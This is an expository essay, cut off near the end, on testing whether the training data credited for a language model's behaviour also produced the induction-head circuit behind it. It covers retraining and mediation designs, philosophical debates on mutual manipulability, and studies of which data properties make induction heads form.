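# Testing whether the training data credited for a behaviour also produced the circuit behind it

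## Explaining a behaviour by its training data and by its internal components

A language model is a computer program that predicts how a text continues. Developers train it on a very large body of text, adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, to improve its predictions. Researchers can therefore explain what a trained model does by studying the text that shaped the weights or the internal components that the weights form. Training data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to a behaviour, while component attribution estimates how much an internal component contributes to it. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* that separate research communities developed the two, each with its own vocabulary.

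For example, the name Dursley appears more than once in the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone*, and even a small model can complete the name when its beginning reappears. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) used this paragraph to study a two-layer model in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. They found that certain internal parts, which they named induction heads, help to predict the repeated names.

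One explanation of the completion is the training text. Ordinary prose repeats names, and some kinds of file repeat almost everything. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) scored passages of training text for their effect on induction heads. The top-ranked passages included XML, LaTeX, program code and a string of the same four meaningless letters repeated many times. This kind of explanation identifies the documents that probably taught the model to repeat. It doesn't explain what the model computes when the second Dursley appears, and a model could in principle learn several different procedures from the same documents.

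The other explanation is the induction head, which finds the earlier "Dursley" and copies what came next. This computation is clear, and a researcher can check it by switching the head off. But the explanation doesn't show why the model has such a head, or whether different training text would have produced one.

### The parts of a model

Most current language models are transformers, neural networks made of a stack of similar layers. They take in text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words; the name Dursley might be split into D, urs and ley. At each token's position, the model passes a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, from layer to layer. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its results to it, so what an early layer adds stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it.

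Attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head assigns a weight to that position and each earlier one, then brings in information from them in proportion to the weights. A head "attends" to a position when it gives that position a large weight. Other parts of the layer, called MLPs, transform the information at a single position. After the last layer, the model turns the residual stream into a score, or logit, for every possible next token, then turns the scores into probabilities.

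The training loss measures how badly the model predicts its training text. It is high when the model gives a low probability to the token that comes next. Training lowers the loss step by step. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights that developers save at one point during training.

A circuit is a set of connected components that carry out an identifiable computation. The components may be attention heads or features. A feature is a direction in the model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing a text) that represents a recognisable property of the input or the model's behaviour. Researchers look for directions because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. A common tool for finding them is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to express the activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions. Barez, Wu and colleagues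 (2026) caution in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that many of the directions sparse autoencoders find may have no causal effect on what the model does.

### The induction circuit

An induction head is an attention head that raises the probability of B as the next token when the context contains A B and then ends with A again. It depends on a previous-token head in an earlier layer. The table shows a short sequence of tokens and, under each, the information that the previous-token head writes to the residual stream.

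| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | Mrs | D | urs | ley | Mr | D |
| Note on the token before | none | Mrs | D | urs | ley | Mr |

At every position, the previous-token head attends to the position just before it and copies that token's identity into the current position. Position 3 now encodes both its own token, "urs", and the token before it, "D".

The induction head then forms a query at position 6, a vector that in this case encodes the current token, D. It compares the query with a key at each earlier position and attends most where the two match. Elhage and colleagues explain that the keys come from the notes, so each key encodes the token before its own position. The head therefore attends most to position 3, the token after the first D.

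Finally, the head copies the token urs from position 3. It adds a vector to the residual stream at position 6, which raises the logit of urs. Once urs is in the context, the same steps produce ley.

The procedure works for any A and B, including pairs that never occurred together in training. It needs two layers because a head working alone scores a pair of positions using only the tokens at those positions, not the tokens before them. Consistent with this, *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) reports finding no induction heads in ordinary one-layer models. The paper also links these heads to in-context learning, in which a model uses material in the prompt to improve at a task without any change to its weights.

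Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research tested this description in a comment published with that paper, replacing the attention patterns of such heads with idealised ones written by hand. For the previous-token head, attending only to the preceding token recovered 99% of the loss difference that switching off the head would cause. For the induction head, a simple matching rule recovered about 65%, and a rule that also matched on two tokens in a row added another 10%, leaving roughly a quarter of the head's contribution unexplained.

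A different procedure can also give this result. In GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, Olsson and colleagues saw evidence that an earlier head finds the previous copy of the current token and passes on its position, and the induction head then attends to the token after that copy.

They therefore define an induction head by what it does on repeated random tokens, whatever the wiring behind it. It must attend to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current one (prefix matching), and it must raise that token's logit (copying). The prefix-matching score measures the attention half. Suppose a block of L random tokens appears twice. The token at position t in the second copy also occurred at position t − L, and its successor there sits at t − L + 1. If A(t, s) is the attention that the head pays from position t to position s, then

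prefix-matching score = average of A(t, t − L + 1) over the positions t in the second copy.

The score is near 1 when nearly all of the head's attention lands where induction requires, and near 0 when almost none does. Olsson and colleagues averaged it over ten sequences, each made of 25 random tokens repeated four times. Random tokens make the test hard because knowing which words usually follow which doesn't help.

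A head with a high score is not necessarily an induction head. Olsson and colleagues found a few heads in their larger models that matched prefixes well but lowered the logit of the matched token. There is also no natural cut-off for the scores. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) uses the 95th percentile of each score as the threshold for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 1,024 heads. About fifty heads pass each threshold, and seven of them pass both.

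### Credit to the data

Training data attribution starts from the question of what a model would do if its developers had left an example out of its training data. The direct way to answer it is leave-one-out retraining, in which researchers train one model on all the data and another on everything except the example. The example's score is the difference between the two models' behaviour, measured for instance by the probability each gives to "urs" after the second "D".

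Measuring the effect of one example by removing it and retraining requires a full training run, and a training corpus can hold many millions of documents. Two runs on the same data also differ in their random starting weights and in the order of the examples. This variation can easily hide the effect of one document, so a careful experimenter repeats every comparison. *LoRIF* (2026) reports such an experiment with GPT2-small on a toy corpus of 1,024 text sequences. Measuring the effect of removing each of 50 sequences, with 50 random seeds, took 2,550 training runs. Doing the same for all 1,024 would have taken more than 51,000.

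Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023) calls repeated retraining of large models prohibitively expensive. Most methods instead estimate the results of retraining. Influence functions, for instance, use a model's gradients to estimate what would change if one training example had slightly more weight. Anthropic applied them to models with up to 52 billion parameters.

Giving a training example extra weight and removing it are different interventions, though, and they may not identify the same examples as influential. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) showed this with a simple image classifier, small enough to compute both effects accurately. The two effects ranked the examples differently. Two methods can therefore credit different data without either being wrong.

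Leave-one-out scores also ignore interactions between examples, as Zhang and colleagues note. This weakness matters for something as common as repetition. If ten thousand XML files teach the model much the same thing, removing any one of them changes almost nothing. Each file then scores near zero, even if the model would never have learned it with all of them removed. Researchers can avoid this problem by removing whole groups of examples at once.

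Even a perfectly accurate score of this kind compares only outputs. If the retrained model completed Dursley exactly as well as before, but through the mechanism seen in GPT-2, the score would be zero and the change would go undetected.

### Credit to the components

Component attribution usually relies on ablation, in which researchers switch off or overwrite a component to see what depends on it. Olsson and colleagues compare this to knocking out a gene. They set one attention head's output to zero at a time and measured the change in the model's predictions, repeating this more than 50,000 times.

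The result depends on how the head is switched off. In a full ablation, everything downstream of the head changes. In the version that Olsson and colleagues mainly report, later heads keep the attention patterns they had in the intact model. This choice may matter little for an induction head, but it matters a great deal for a previous-token head, which contributes to the circuit only by affecting where a later head attends. Freezing the attention patterns preserves that contribution even when the previous-token head is switched off.

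Redundancy can also mislead, because removing a component may have little effect when others can do the same work. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) trained a two-layer model on a small matching task, which it solved with 99.99% accuracy. Accuracy was still about 98% when the strongest induction head was removed. It was also about 98% when that head was kept and all the others in its layer were turned off, so the head could do most of the task even though removing it made little difference.

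Better ablations can solve such problems, but they cannot show which training data produced a component. An ablation only compares a finished model with the same model minus a part. If two developers had arrived at identical weights from different text, every ablation would give the same results on both models.

Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher, has made this point for years. The geneticist Theodosius Dobzhansky said that nothing in biology makes sense except in the light of evolution. Saphra adapted his remark in Quanta Magazine (2025), replacing biology with AI and evolution with stochastic gradient descent, the standard training algorithm. The title of The Gradient's *Interpretability Creationism* mocks methods that look only at a model's final state. According to *Position* (2026), most circuit analysis still examines a single model, and often a single checkpoint.

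A series of checkpoints can show when a head appeared, but not which training text produced it. Olsson and colleagues saved 200 checkpoints for each of their small models and saw the prefix-matching scores rise within a short stretch of training. But much else in a model changes over the same stretch, and Singh and colleagues count evidence from checkpoints as correlational.

Anthropic predicted in 2023 that work starting from behaviour and work starting from circuits would eventually "meet in the middle". One way to combine them is a retraining experiment. Researchers would remove or rewrite the examples that data attribution credits with the completion of "Dursley", train the model again, and examine the new model's attention heads as well as its predictions. This would test whether the component credited with the completion still forms when the credited data are changed.

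## What the combined test changes and what each outcome shows

Suppose that data attribution credits a set of repetitive files with the Dursley completion, and component attribution credits an induction head. Anyone who accepts both explanations is likely to combine them: the files taught the model to complete the name by leading it to form the head. This claim has two links, one from the data to the mechanism and one from the mechanism to the behaviour. But the files might also have helped in some other way, for instance by strengthening a different copying head. That gives two possible routes:

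- data → induction head → completion
- data → other parts of the model → completion

Statisticians call an effect indirect, or mediated, if it passes through the mechanism and direct if it does not. Training data can affect a language model's output only by changing the weights, so "direct" here means through weights outside the mechanism under study.

A cross-level test, meaning a retraining experiment that measures both the mechanism and the behaviour, intervenes where both routes begin.

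### The four outcomes

| Result of removing the credited data | Data explanation | Component explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit lost, behaviour lost | Supported | Survives, but without proof |
| Circuit lost, behaviour kept | Damaged: the behaviour did not need these data | Damaged: the behaviour did not need this circuit |
| Circuit kept, behaviour lost | Supported for the behaviour, damaged for the circuit | Damaged: the circuit was not enough |
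| Circuit kept, behaviour kept | Damaged: neither one needed these data | Untested |

If a model retrained without the credited files lacks the circuit but still shows the behaviour, the original model may still have relied on the circuit, because the retrained model could have learned a substitute. The result refutes only the stronger claim that the behaviour requires this circuit. Ablations in the retrained model can show which components produce the behaviour instead.

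If the behaviour disappears but the circuit survives, the data probably affected the behaviour through something other than that circuit. Before concluding this, researchers should check that the circuit isn't damaged in a way their score doesn't measure. A head could keep a high prefix-matching score after it stops raising the right token's logit.

If removing the credited files from training changes neither the behaviour nor the circuit, the result doesn't test the component explanation, because the circuit was not disturbed. It is evidence against the data explanation, although other files of the same kind may have made up for the missing ones.

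In the remaining result, the model loses both the behaviour and the circuit. Chen and colleagues report this kind of decline in induction heads and in-context learning. The combined claim predicts this result, but so do other explanations.

### Why removal alone is not enough

If training on the repetitive files produced both the induction head and a separate copying mechanism, and only the second mechanism completed "Dursley", removing the files would weaken both the head and the completion, even though the head contributed nothing to the completion.

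Philosophers of biology have argued about a similar inference. In 2007 Carl Craver proposed a test, mutual manipulability, for whether a part belongs to the mechanism behind some behaviour of a whole: changing either the part or the behaviour should change the other. For example, when someone touches a mimosa, its leaves fold and certain cells release potassium. A researcher can intervene on the part by blocking the potassium channels, and on the whole by touching the plant.

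In *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness*, Baumgartner and Gebharter object that the touch affects both the movement and the cells, rather than changing the cells through the movement. They call such an intervention fat-handed, meaning that it influences its outcome along more than one causal path. Correlated changes then fit two models equally well, one in which the cells make up the movement and one in which the touch merely causes both.

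Craver, Glennan and Povich answered by revising the test in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*. They treat the mechanism as a process with an input and an output, and look for parts that lie causally between them. This suits a language model well, because the prompt is the input, the prediction is the output, and the head's activity is a stage between them. They also argue that fat-handedness is a problem only when an intervention changes two variables that could each produce the effect independently. A plant's movement and the activity of its own cells aren't independent causes in this sense.

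That reply doesn't help with the removal of training data. Training on the files could produce either or both of the two competing copying mechanisms, and either mechanism could complete the name.

Baumgartner and Gebharter suggest gathering further evidence by continuing to look for an intervention that changes the whole without changing the part. Repeated failure to find one supports the claim that the part belongs to the mechanism, but can never prove it. For training data, this would mean trying many different removals. A removal that harmed the completion but left the head intact would reveal a separate route. Intervening on the mechanism itself is usually quicker.

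### The further runs

Removing any examples leaves a model with less to learn from, so researchers need a comparison run that loses the same number of randomly chosen examples. Random text is a lenient comparison because files full of markup differ from average text in many ways, any of which could matter. Chen and colleagues used a stricter control in an experiment that added text instead of removing it. They matched the comparison text to the credited text on repeated two- and three-token sequences, domain, and entropy (a measure of unpredictability). The credited text still had the larger effect.

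Another run keeps all the data but blocks the mechanism. Barez and colleagues point out that ablating an induction head in a finished model shows only that the ability depends on the head at that checkpoint, not that the head's formation caused the ability to develop. Blocking the head throughout training addresses that causal question, but it also leaves time for a substitute to form.

Removing the data and restoring the mechanism tests the chain most directly. If the data acted through the mechanism, restoring it should bring back much of the behaviour. Researchers might overwrite the head's attention with a handwritten pattern, as Scherlis did in his test of induction heads. But if the original head was imperfect, a perfect pattern would restore more of the behaviour than that head produced. If they transplant the head's weights instead, they also need a working previous-token head, because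 an induction head can't find matches without the information it supplies about which token came before.

Ideally, all these runs share a starting point. Barez and colleagues describe the forked-run experiment, in which researchers continue training several times from one checkpoint and vary a single factor. If the circuit forms early, the fork has to come before its formation window.

### An invented example

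The numbers below are invented. "Behaviour" is the percentage of repeated names that the model completes correctly.

| Run | Circuit score | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| All data | 0.50 | 80% |
| Random removal of equal size | 0.49 | 79% |
| Credited data removed | 0.10 | 35% |
| Credited data removed, mechanism restored | 0.50 | 70% |
| All data, mechanism held down | 0.10 | 50% |

Removing the credited data costs 45 percentage points, while removing the same amount of random text costs one. The loss therefore depends on which examples the researchers remove. Restoring the mechanism recovers 35 of the 45 points:

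restored share = (70 − 35) / (80 − 35) = 35/45 ≈ 78%.

The other 10 points reflect effects of the data that the restored mechanism can't replace.

The blocked run gives a second estimate. Holding the mechanism down to 0.10 while keeping the data lowers the score by 80 − 50 = 30 points, or about 67% of the total effect. The two estimates differ because the mechanism adds more when the credited data are absent (35 points) than when they are present (30 points). This may be because the data also build a partial backup that softens the loss when the mechanism is blocked. Reporting only one of these shares hides this interaction.

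Neither share can be estimated precisely without repeated runs. If the restored model's result varied between 67% and 73% across random seeds, the restored share would range from 71% to 84%. The uncertainty is much larger when the total effect is small. If the removal had lowered the behaviour only from 80% to 76%, restored results of 76% and 82% would give shares of 0% and 150%. Barez and colleagues warn that when ratios of this form are used to evaluate circuits, the denominator can approach zero and the value can fall below 0 or rise above 1.

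### When the share measures mediation

The calculation compares the behaviour at mechanism scores of 0.50 and 0.10 because the model has those scores with and without the credited data. *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects* (2010) separates mediation effects, which use the values that the treatment produces, from controlled effects, which use values that the experimenter picks. Ablating a head to zero measures a controlled effect. In the example, it would push the mechanism score lower than removing the data did.

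Pearl (2014), in *Interpretation and Identification of Causal Mediation*, sets out general conditions for estimating direct and indirect effects. In a common version, the treatment must be as good as randomly assigned, and so must the mediator, given the treatment and whatever the researchers measured beforehand. *Causal Mediation and Sensitivity Analysis for Mixed-Scale Data* (2021) explains that randomising the treatment secures only the first condition. In the JOBS II study, for instance, the mediator was people's confidence in their ability to look for work. Nobody could assign that at random, so the analysis assumes, with no way to check, that the researchers had measured every common cause of confidence and the final outcome.

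Training experiments have two advantages over such studies. Researchers can repeat a run from the same checkpoint with and without the data, whereas nobody can observe the same person both treated and untreated. Researchers can also set the mechanism instead of just recording it.

The second advantage matters because the credited data may change something else that affects both the circuit and the behaviour. Previous-token heads are a plausible example, since they could serve several copying circuits. *Semiparametric theory for causal mediation analysis* (2012) cites a proof by Avin, Shpitser and Pearl that when the treatment affects such a confounder, data on the treatment, mediator and outcome can't separate the direct and indirect effects without further assumptions, even if researchers measured the confounder. Comparing circuit scores and behaviour across many retrained models therefore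 can't replace the restored run.

Restoring the mechanism replaces the assumption about common causes with the more practical assumption that the restoration returns the mechanism to its earlier state and changes nothing else. If a transplanted head also improved grammar, it would inflate the share. Researchers can check for such side effects on unrelated tasks, or restore the mechanism by two methods and compare the shares.

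### Prevention, delay and weakening

A score of 0.10 at one checkpoint is ambiguous. With further training, the circuit's score in the invented example might rise to 0.50, which would mean the removal delayed the circuit. It might instead settle at 0.30, which would mean the removal weakened the circuit, or stay at 0.10, which would mean the removal prevented it from forming, at least for the length of the run. To tell these apart, researchers need to train well past the usual formation window and record both when the score rises and the level it settles at.

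A delay in the circuit's formation also tests whether the behaviour depends on the circuit. If the circuit forms 500 steps late, a behaviour that depends on it should improve late too. If the behaviour improves on schedule, the improvement must have another source.

Chen and colleagues describe deleting influential examples as a test of necessity and duplicating them as a test of sufficiency. But their models eventually reached similar scores either way, so the examples were necessary only for the heads to form as early as they did. Duplicating the examples also doesn't show that they would be sufficient alone, because the model still trains on everything else.

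Blocking a mechanism tests whether the behaviour needs it, and restoring it tests whether it is enough to produce the behaviour when the rest of the retrained model is working normally. Barez and colleagues describe a stricter test of sufficiency, which replaces the activity of everything outside the circuit with reference values and measures how much of the behaviour remains. A circuit could easily pass the restoration test and fail this one.

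### How agreement can come cheaply

An attribution method can seem to succeed because researchers judge it by the quantity it was built to predict. To score training examples for their effect on a component, they need a probe, a number that measures how well the component works. If they later judge the retrained model by the same probe, a good result shows that the method predicted the probe's value, but it gives little evidence about the behaviour.

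Chen and colleagues' framework allows the two measures to be identical. They are nearly identical for previous-token heads, since both use the attention paid to the preceding token. For induction heads, the probe measures how much the head raises the correct token's logit, while the later score measures attention. Chen and colleagues also ablated the head on a separate copying task and found that its contribution to the correct answer followed the same pattern as the attention score. These checks are useful, but they all use artificial sequences with repeated tokens. Completing names in ordinary prose would be a more independent test of behaviour.

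Broad changes to the data create a different problem, because a removal that disrupts many mechanisms will often harm the chosen circuit and behaviour together. Removals can also have unintended effects. Barez and colleagues cite work in which deleting some people's personal information from the training data made a model memorise more of what remained about others. Measuring several unrelated circuits and behaviours shows how selective a removal was. If they all decline by similar amounts, a joint decline in the chosen circuit and behaviour means little.

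A circuit can also shift from one head to others. In the larger of two models that Chen and colleagues compared, with 160 million parameters, the intervention lowered one head's induction score by 0.26 while other heads grew stronger. In the model with 14 million parameters, no head's score changed by more than about 0.1, and most moved in the same direction. A researcher who tracked only one head in the larger model could report that the circuit had disappeared when it had moved to other heads. If the behaviour also weakened for some other reason, the behaviour and circuit results would appear to agree.

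Researchers should therefore match heads between runs by what they do, for example by comparing the strongest induction heads wherever they appear. This introduces a selection effect, since the best of many noisy scores tends to be too high. Researchers can avoid this effect by choosing the heads on one set of sequences and measuring them on another.

### How much agreement proves

The best argument for the combined test is that two separate tests can both succeed even when the first cause doesn't produce the final effect. Craver and colleagues illustrate this with a roundworm. Brushing its head makes a certain neuron fire faster, and extreme stimulation of that neuron can kill it. But brushing the head will never kill the neuron, because it doesn't make the neuron fire nearly fast enough. Craver and colleagues therefore require the two experiments to change the intermediate step in the same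 way and by overlapping amounts.

Training data could fail in the same way. Removing the credited files might lower a circuit's score from 0.50 to 0.40, while an ablation shows that the behaviour collapses when the score is zero. Both attributions would be correct, but the behaviour might not change between 0.50 and 0.40. Measuring the circuit's score and the behaviour in the same retrained model shows whether removing the files changes the circuit enough to change the behaviour.

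The two kinds of attribution also have different weaknesses. Scoring training examples one at a time misses redundancy among documents, and ablating heads one at a time misses redundancy among heads, so a mistake in one need not produce a matching mistake in the other. Retraining also gives researchers a new model on which to test a component explanation they developed on the original.

However, joining two levels of description does not make agreement between the data evidence and the circuit evidence any stronger. *Rethinking interlevel experiments* argues that the revised version of Craver's test reduces the relation between part and whole to causal mediation. If so, evidence about data and circuits concerns successive links in one causal chain, and it needs the same controls as any other mediation study. Baumgartner and Casini, in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*,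 call the criticism of the original mutual manipulability test decisive. Showing that a circuit and a behaviour change together would repeat the inference that the critics attacked.

How strongly the result supports the component explanation depends on how often the two would fall together if that explanation were wrong. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the explanation has an even chance of being right, and that the two would fall together 80% of the time if it were right. If they would fall together 20% of the time if it were wrong, seeing them do so raises the chance that it is right to 80%. If they would fall together 60% of the time if it were wrong, because the removal was broad or the measures overlapped, the chance rises only to about 57%.

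Removal with a good random control therefore tests the data explanation much more severely than the component explanation. It can show that the circuit and the behaviour both depended on the removed examples, but testing whether the behaviour depended on them through the circuit requires runs that block or restore the mechanism. Chen and colleagues say that their method isn't a complete mediation analysis, and that the changes in induction heads and in-context learning may still have hidden common causes.

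## Properties of the training data that decide whether induction heads form

Researchers can more easily judge whether an attribution method has credited the right examples if they already know what kind of data produces an induction head. Several groups have worked this out for small models. They design and vary a whole training distribution rather than score single examples. They train models from scratch on different versions of the distribution and record which versions lead to in-context learning or an induction head.

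### Memory against context

The early evidence came from images. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) trained a 12-layer transformer on Omniglot, a dataset of 1,623 handwritten characters with 20 drawings of each. The model saw eight drawings, each followed by a label, and then had to label a ninth. Each character kept the same label throughout training, so the model could memorise the labels in its weights, which the paper calls in-weights learning. If the ninth drawing's character had already appeared in the sequence, the model could also copy the label from there.

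To tell these strategies apart, Chan and colleagues tested the model on sequences that only one strategy could solve. The test of in-context learning used four drawings each of two characters absent from training, which were randomly assigned the labels 0 and 1. The test of memory used a character from training that appeared nowhere else in the sequence.

Burstiness is the tendency of an item to occur in clusters. The name Dursley, for example, appears often in one series of books and rarely elsewhere. In a bursty training sequence, the final character had already appeared three times. A second character also appeared three times, so that the model could not succeed by giving the most common label. As the share of bursty sequences rose, in-context learning improved and memory got worse.

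Other changes to the data had the same effect when 90% of the sequences were bursty. Chan and colleagues raised the number of characters from 100 to 1,600, which made each one rarer, and then to 12,800 by rotating and flipping the drawings. They gave each character several possible labels and kept its label constant within a sequence but not between sequences. They also replaced a single fixed image of each character with varied drawings. All these changes hinder memorising more than they hinder copying.

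When every character was equally common, the models did well at either memorising characters or using the context, but not both. A Zipfian distribution, in which a few items are very common and many are rare, removed the trade-off. With an exponent of about 1, close to that of many natural languages, the model memorised the ten most common characters and still used the context for new ones. Recurrent networks of the same size never learned to use the context, whatever the data.

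Chan and colleagues measured accuracy and didn't look for a circuit. In *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning*, Reddy (2024) rebuilt the task in a network small enough to inspect, with two attention layers of one head each and a small classifier on top. Reddy replaced the drawings with random vectors. Burstiness, the number of classes, variation within a class and a Zipfian distribution all had the effects Chan and colleagues reported.

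Reddy then tracked two things: how strongly tokens in the first layer attended to the token before them, and how strongly the final item attended to the correct label in the second layer. In all six runs, both rose abruptly at the same time as in-context accuracy. Since this timing is only a correlation, he also replaced the attention layers with a formula that had two adjustable numbers, one for the strength of previous-token attention and one for the strength of matching. Trained with the same kind of classifier, this simplified induction head reproduced all the data effects. That is good evidence that an induction head competing with memory can explain Chan and colleagues' results, although Reddy acknowledges that larger models may use other mechanisms.

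One of Reddy's experiments showed that the head's formation also depended on a feature of the data unrelated to repetition. Before the abrupt rise, the network learned to guess among the eight labels present in the sequence instead of all 32, which raised its accuracy from 1/32 to 1/8. He made this guess useless by limiting the task to eight labels and putting each one in every sequence. Only two of six runs of a reduced model then learned the in-context solution, and the full network no longer learned it reliably either.

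Whether the repetition is exact can also matter. In the image experiments of *Unlocking In-Context Learning for Natural Datasets Beyond Language Modelling* (2025), induction heads formed only when a bursty sequence contained an exact copy of the query image. This is in tension with Chan and colleagues' finding that varied drawings help. Perhaps two pictures of the same class in a natural dataset have too little in common for an attention head to match them early in training.

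More recent theory puts the competition with memory into a formula. Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, analyse a two-layer transformer that completes pairs of tokens. A share f of the tokens is rare, so the model can't memorise their partners. The others have a usual partner but take a different one with probability v. The model memorises the usual partners early. From then on, the gradient that builds the induction head shrinks to a fraction of its former size:

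remaining fraction = f + (1 − f)v.

The induction head develops on the share of the data that memorization predicts incorrectly. If 10% of tokens are rare and the others have an unusual partner 10% of the time, that share is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19, so the head gets about a fifth of the signal and forms later. Burstiness makes it form earlier, because the gradient is about b times as large when the relevant pair occurs b times among many irrelevant ones.

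The proof relies on simplifications, including orthogonal embeddings, fixed output maps and an average over the whole data distribution. It also predicts the size of a gradient, not the training step at which a head will appear. But it explains why so many properties of the data had the same effect in the image experiments.

### Frequent and reliable repeats in text

In the image task, the model predicts one label at the end of each sequence. A language model predicts every token, and most repeated words don't bring the same next word with them. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, therefore measure repetition with two numbers. Frequency is the share of tokens that have already occurred in the same context. Reliability is the share of those repeated tokens that are followed by the same token as before. They illustrate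 both with a sequence of ten tokens:

| Token | A | B | C | D | E | F | A | B | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seen before? | no | no | no | no | no | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Same next token as before? | | | | | | | yes | no | yes | no |

Four of the ten tokens are repeats, so the frequency is 0.4. A leads to B again and E leads to F again, but B now leads to E instead of C, and nothing follows the last F. Two of the four repeats keep their successor, so the reliability is 0.5. Frequency measures how often a model gets the chance to copy, and reliability measures how often copying would be right.

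To vary frequency and reliability independently, Aoyama and colleagues generated text from the token-pair statistics of Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages. They generated the first half of each 64-token sequence without constraints and controlled the frequency and reliability in the second half. They trained 60 two-layer models, one for each combination of ten frequencies between 0.01 and 0.9 and six reliabilities between 0.1 and 0.9.

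At a reliability of 0.1, no induction heads formed at any frequency. At a frequency of 0.1, they formed whenever the reliability was 0.3 or more. Reliability thus mattered more than the sheer number of repeated pairs. A frequency of 0.9 with a reliability of 0.1 gives exactly as many repeated pairs as the reverse, yet only the reverse produced heads. A curve fitted to the results marks where the best head's prefix-matching score reaches about one half:

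reliability = 0.156 × frequency^(−0.378).

By this formula, a frequency of 0.9 requires a reliability of about 0.16, a frequency of 0.1 requires about 0.37, and a frequency of 0.01 requires about 0.89.

The formula doesn't hold for ordinary text. In 64-token stretches of their Common Crawl sample, Aoyama and colleagues measured a frequency of 0.17 and a reliability of 0.07. The fitted model predicts almost no prefix matching at those values, yet induction heads emerged in a model trained on this text with a 64-token context. One likely reason is that the generator gave every token the same chance of repeating its successor. In real prose, names and technical terms are followed by the same token much more reliably than words like "the", and an average over all tokens hides this difference. It is therefore safer to apply the direction of the effect to real corpora than the position of the curve.

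Aoyama and colleagues also tested whether repetition alone is enough to produce induction heads. They generated text from nine random processes that differed in whether each token influenced the next, whether tokens fell into categories, and how unequal the token frequencies were. With frequency and reliability both at 0.1, none of the processes produced induction heads. With both at 0.9, heads formed in every process where each token influenced the next and in none of the others. Near the boundary, at a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3, heads formed in only one process, which had Zipfian token frequencies, categories and tokens that influenced the next.

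These conclusions rest on the prefix-matching score. Some models trained on the highly repetitive text without local influence completed repeated pairs and had heads that raised the right token's logit, even though no head scored well on prefix matching. Aoyama and colleagues don't explain this, but suggest that another copying mechanism may be at work. A researcher who tracked only this attention score would have concluded that the data produced no copying circuit.

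### When the heads emerge

For natural text, Aoyama and colleagues trained models on a billion tokens of Common Crawl while varying the batch size B (the number of sequences in each update of the weights) and the context size C (the number of tokens in each sequence). They fitted this formula to 35 models, including six from the public Pythia family:

updates before emergence = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62).

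With 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens per update, it predicts that induction heads emerge after about 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens. With 128 sequences per update, it predicts fewer updates, about 1,300, but more tokens, about 170 million. Model size made no measurable difference from 50 million to 7 billion parameters.

The paper reports a correlation of 0.986 between predicted and observed token counts. This makes the formula look somewhat more accurate than it is, because both counts depend on batch size and context size. In a stricter check, Aoyama and colleagues fitted the formula to four fifths of the models and predicted the number of updates for the rest. The formula explained between 77% and 93% of the variation.

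No induction heads formed with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer, which rarely contain a repeated pair. To separate the effect of repetition from that of context size, the experimenters fixed the context at 64 tokens and chose natural passages so that a set share of them contained a repeated pair. More repetition made the heads stronger but didn't significantly change when they began to form. When only 30% of the passages had a repeated pair, no heads formed. This evidence is valuable because the text is real, but passages without a repeated pair probably also differ from the others in style and subject.

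Other work finds that repetition does change the timing. Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, study how attention learns to concentrate on a few tokens. At the start of training, attention is spread evenly, so one relevant token among T gets a weight of only 1/T. The rest of the network must learn from this faint signal before attention has any reason to sharpen. In their simplified model, leaving aside a logarithmic factor, the initial plateau in the loss lasts for a time proportional to

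T√d / B,

where d is the dimension of the input and B is now the number of times the relevant token appears. Twice the length means twice the wait, and a second appearance of the token halves it.

Zucchet and colleagues then trained transformers on an associative recall task, in which a sequence lists pairs of tokens and the model must recall the partner of one of them. Models usually solve this task with an induction head. Repeating the queried token within the sequence made the ability emerge up to four times sooner, even on test sequences with no repetition. The disagreement with Aoyama and colleagues may come partly from how each group defined emergence. Zucchet and colleagues used the point where accuracy reached 5%, whereas Aoyama and colleagues used the point where the attention score starts to climb. A head that starts forming at the usual time but grows faster would count as early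 only under the 5% definition.

Context length also appears to have opposite effects in the recall task and in natural text. Doubling the number of pairs in the recall task delayed emergence almost fivefold, and *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) likewise finds that longer contexts slow induction heads down. In natural text, induction heads emerged earlier when contexts were longer. Aoyama and colleagues point out that a longer stretch of prose provides more tokens per update and more repeated pairs, while a longer recall sequence mainly adds distractors. There was a hint that induction heads emerged later in their own models at the largest context sizes, but they couldn't establish the cause.

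Batch size and context size therefore have to stay fixed in a retraining experiment. If removing the credited files also shortens the sequences, an induction head that forms late can't be attributed to their removal.

### When position can replace matching

Training data full of repetition can teach a model a positional shortcut instead of induction. In *From Shortcut to Induction Head*, Kawata, Song and colleagues (2025) study sequences that contain a run of irrelevant tokens, a trigger followed by an output token, another irrelevant run, and the trigger again. The model must then predict the output token, which an induction head can do. But in the training data the two runs always have equal length, so the answer is always at position (T + 1)/2, where T is the position of the second trigger. A head that attends to that position gets every training sequence right but fails when the runs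 differ in length.

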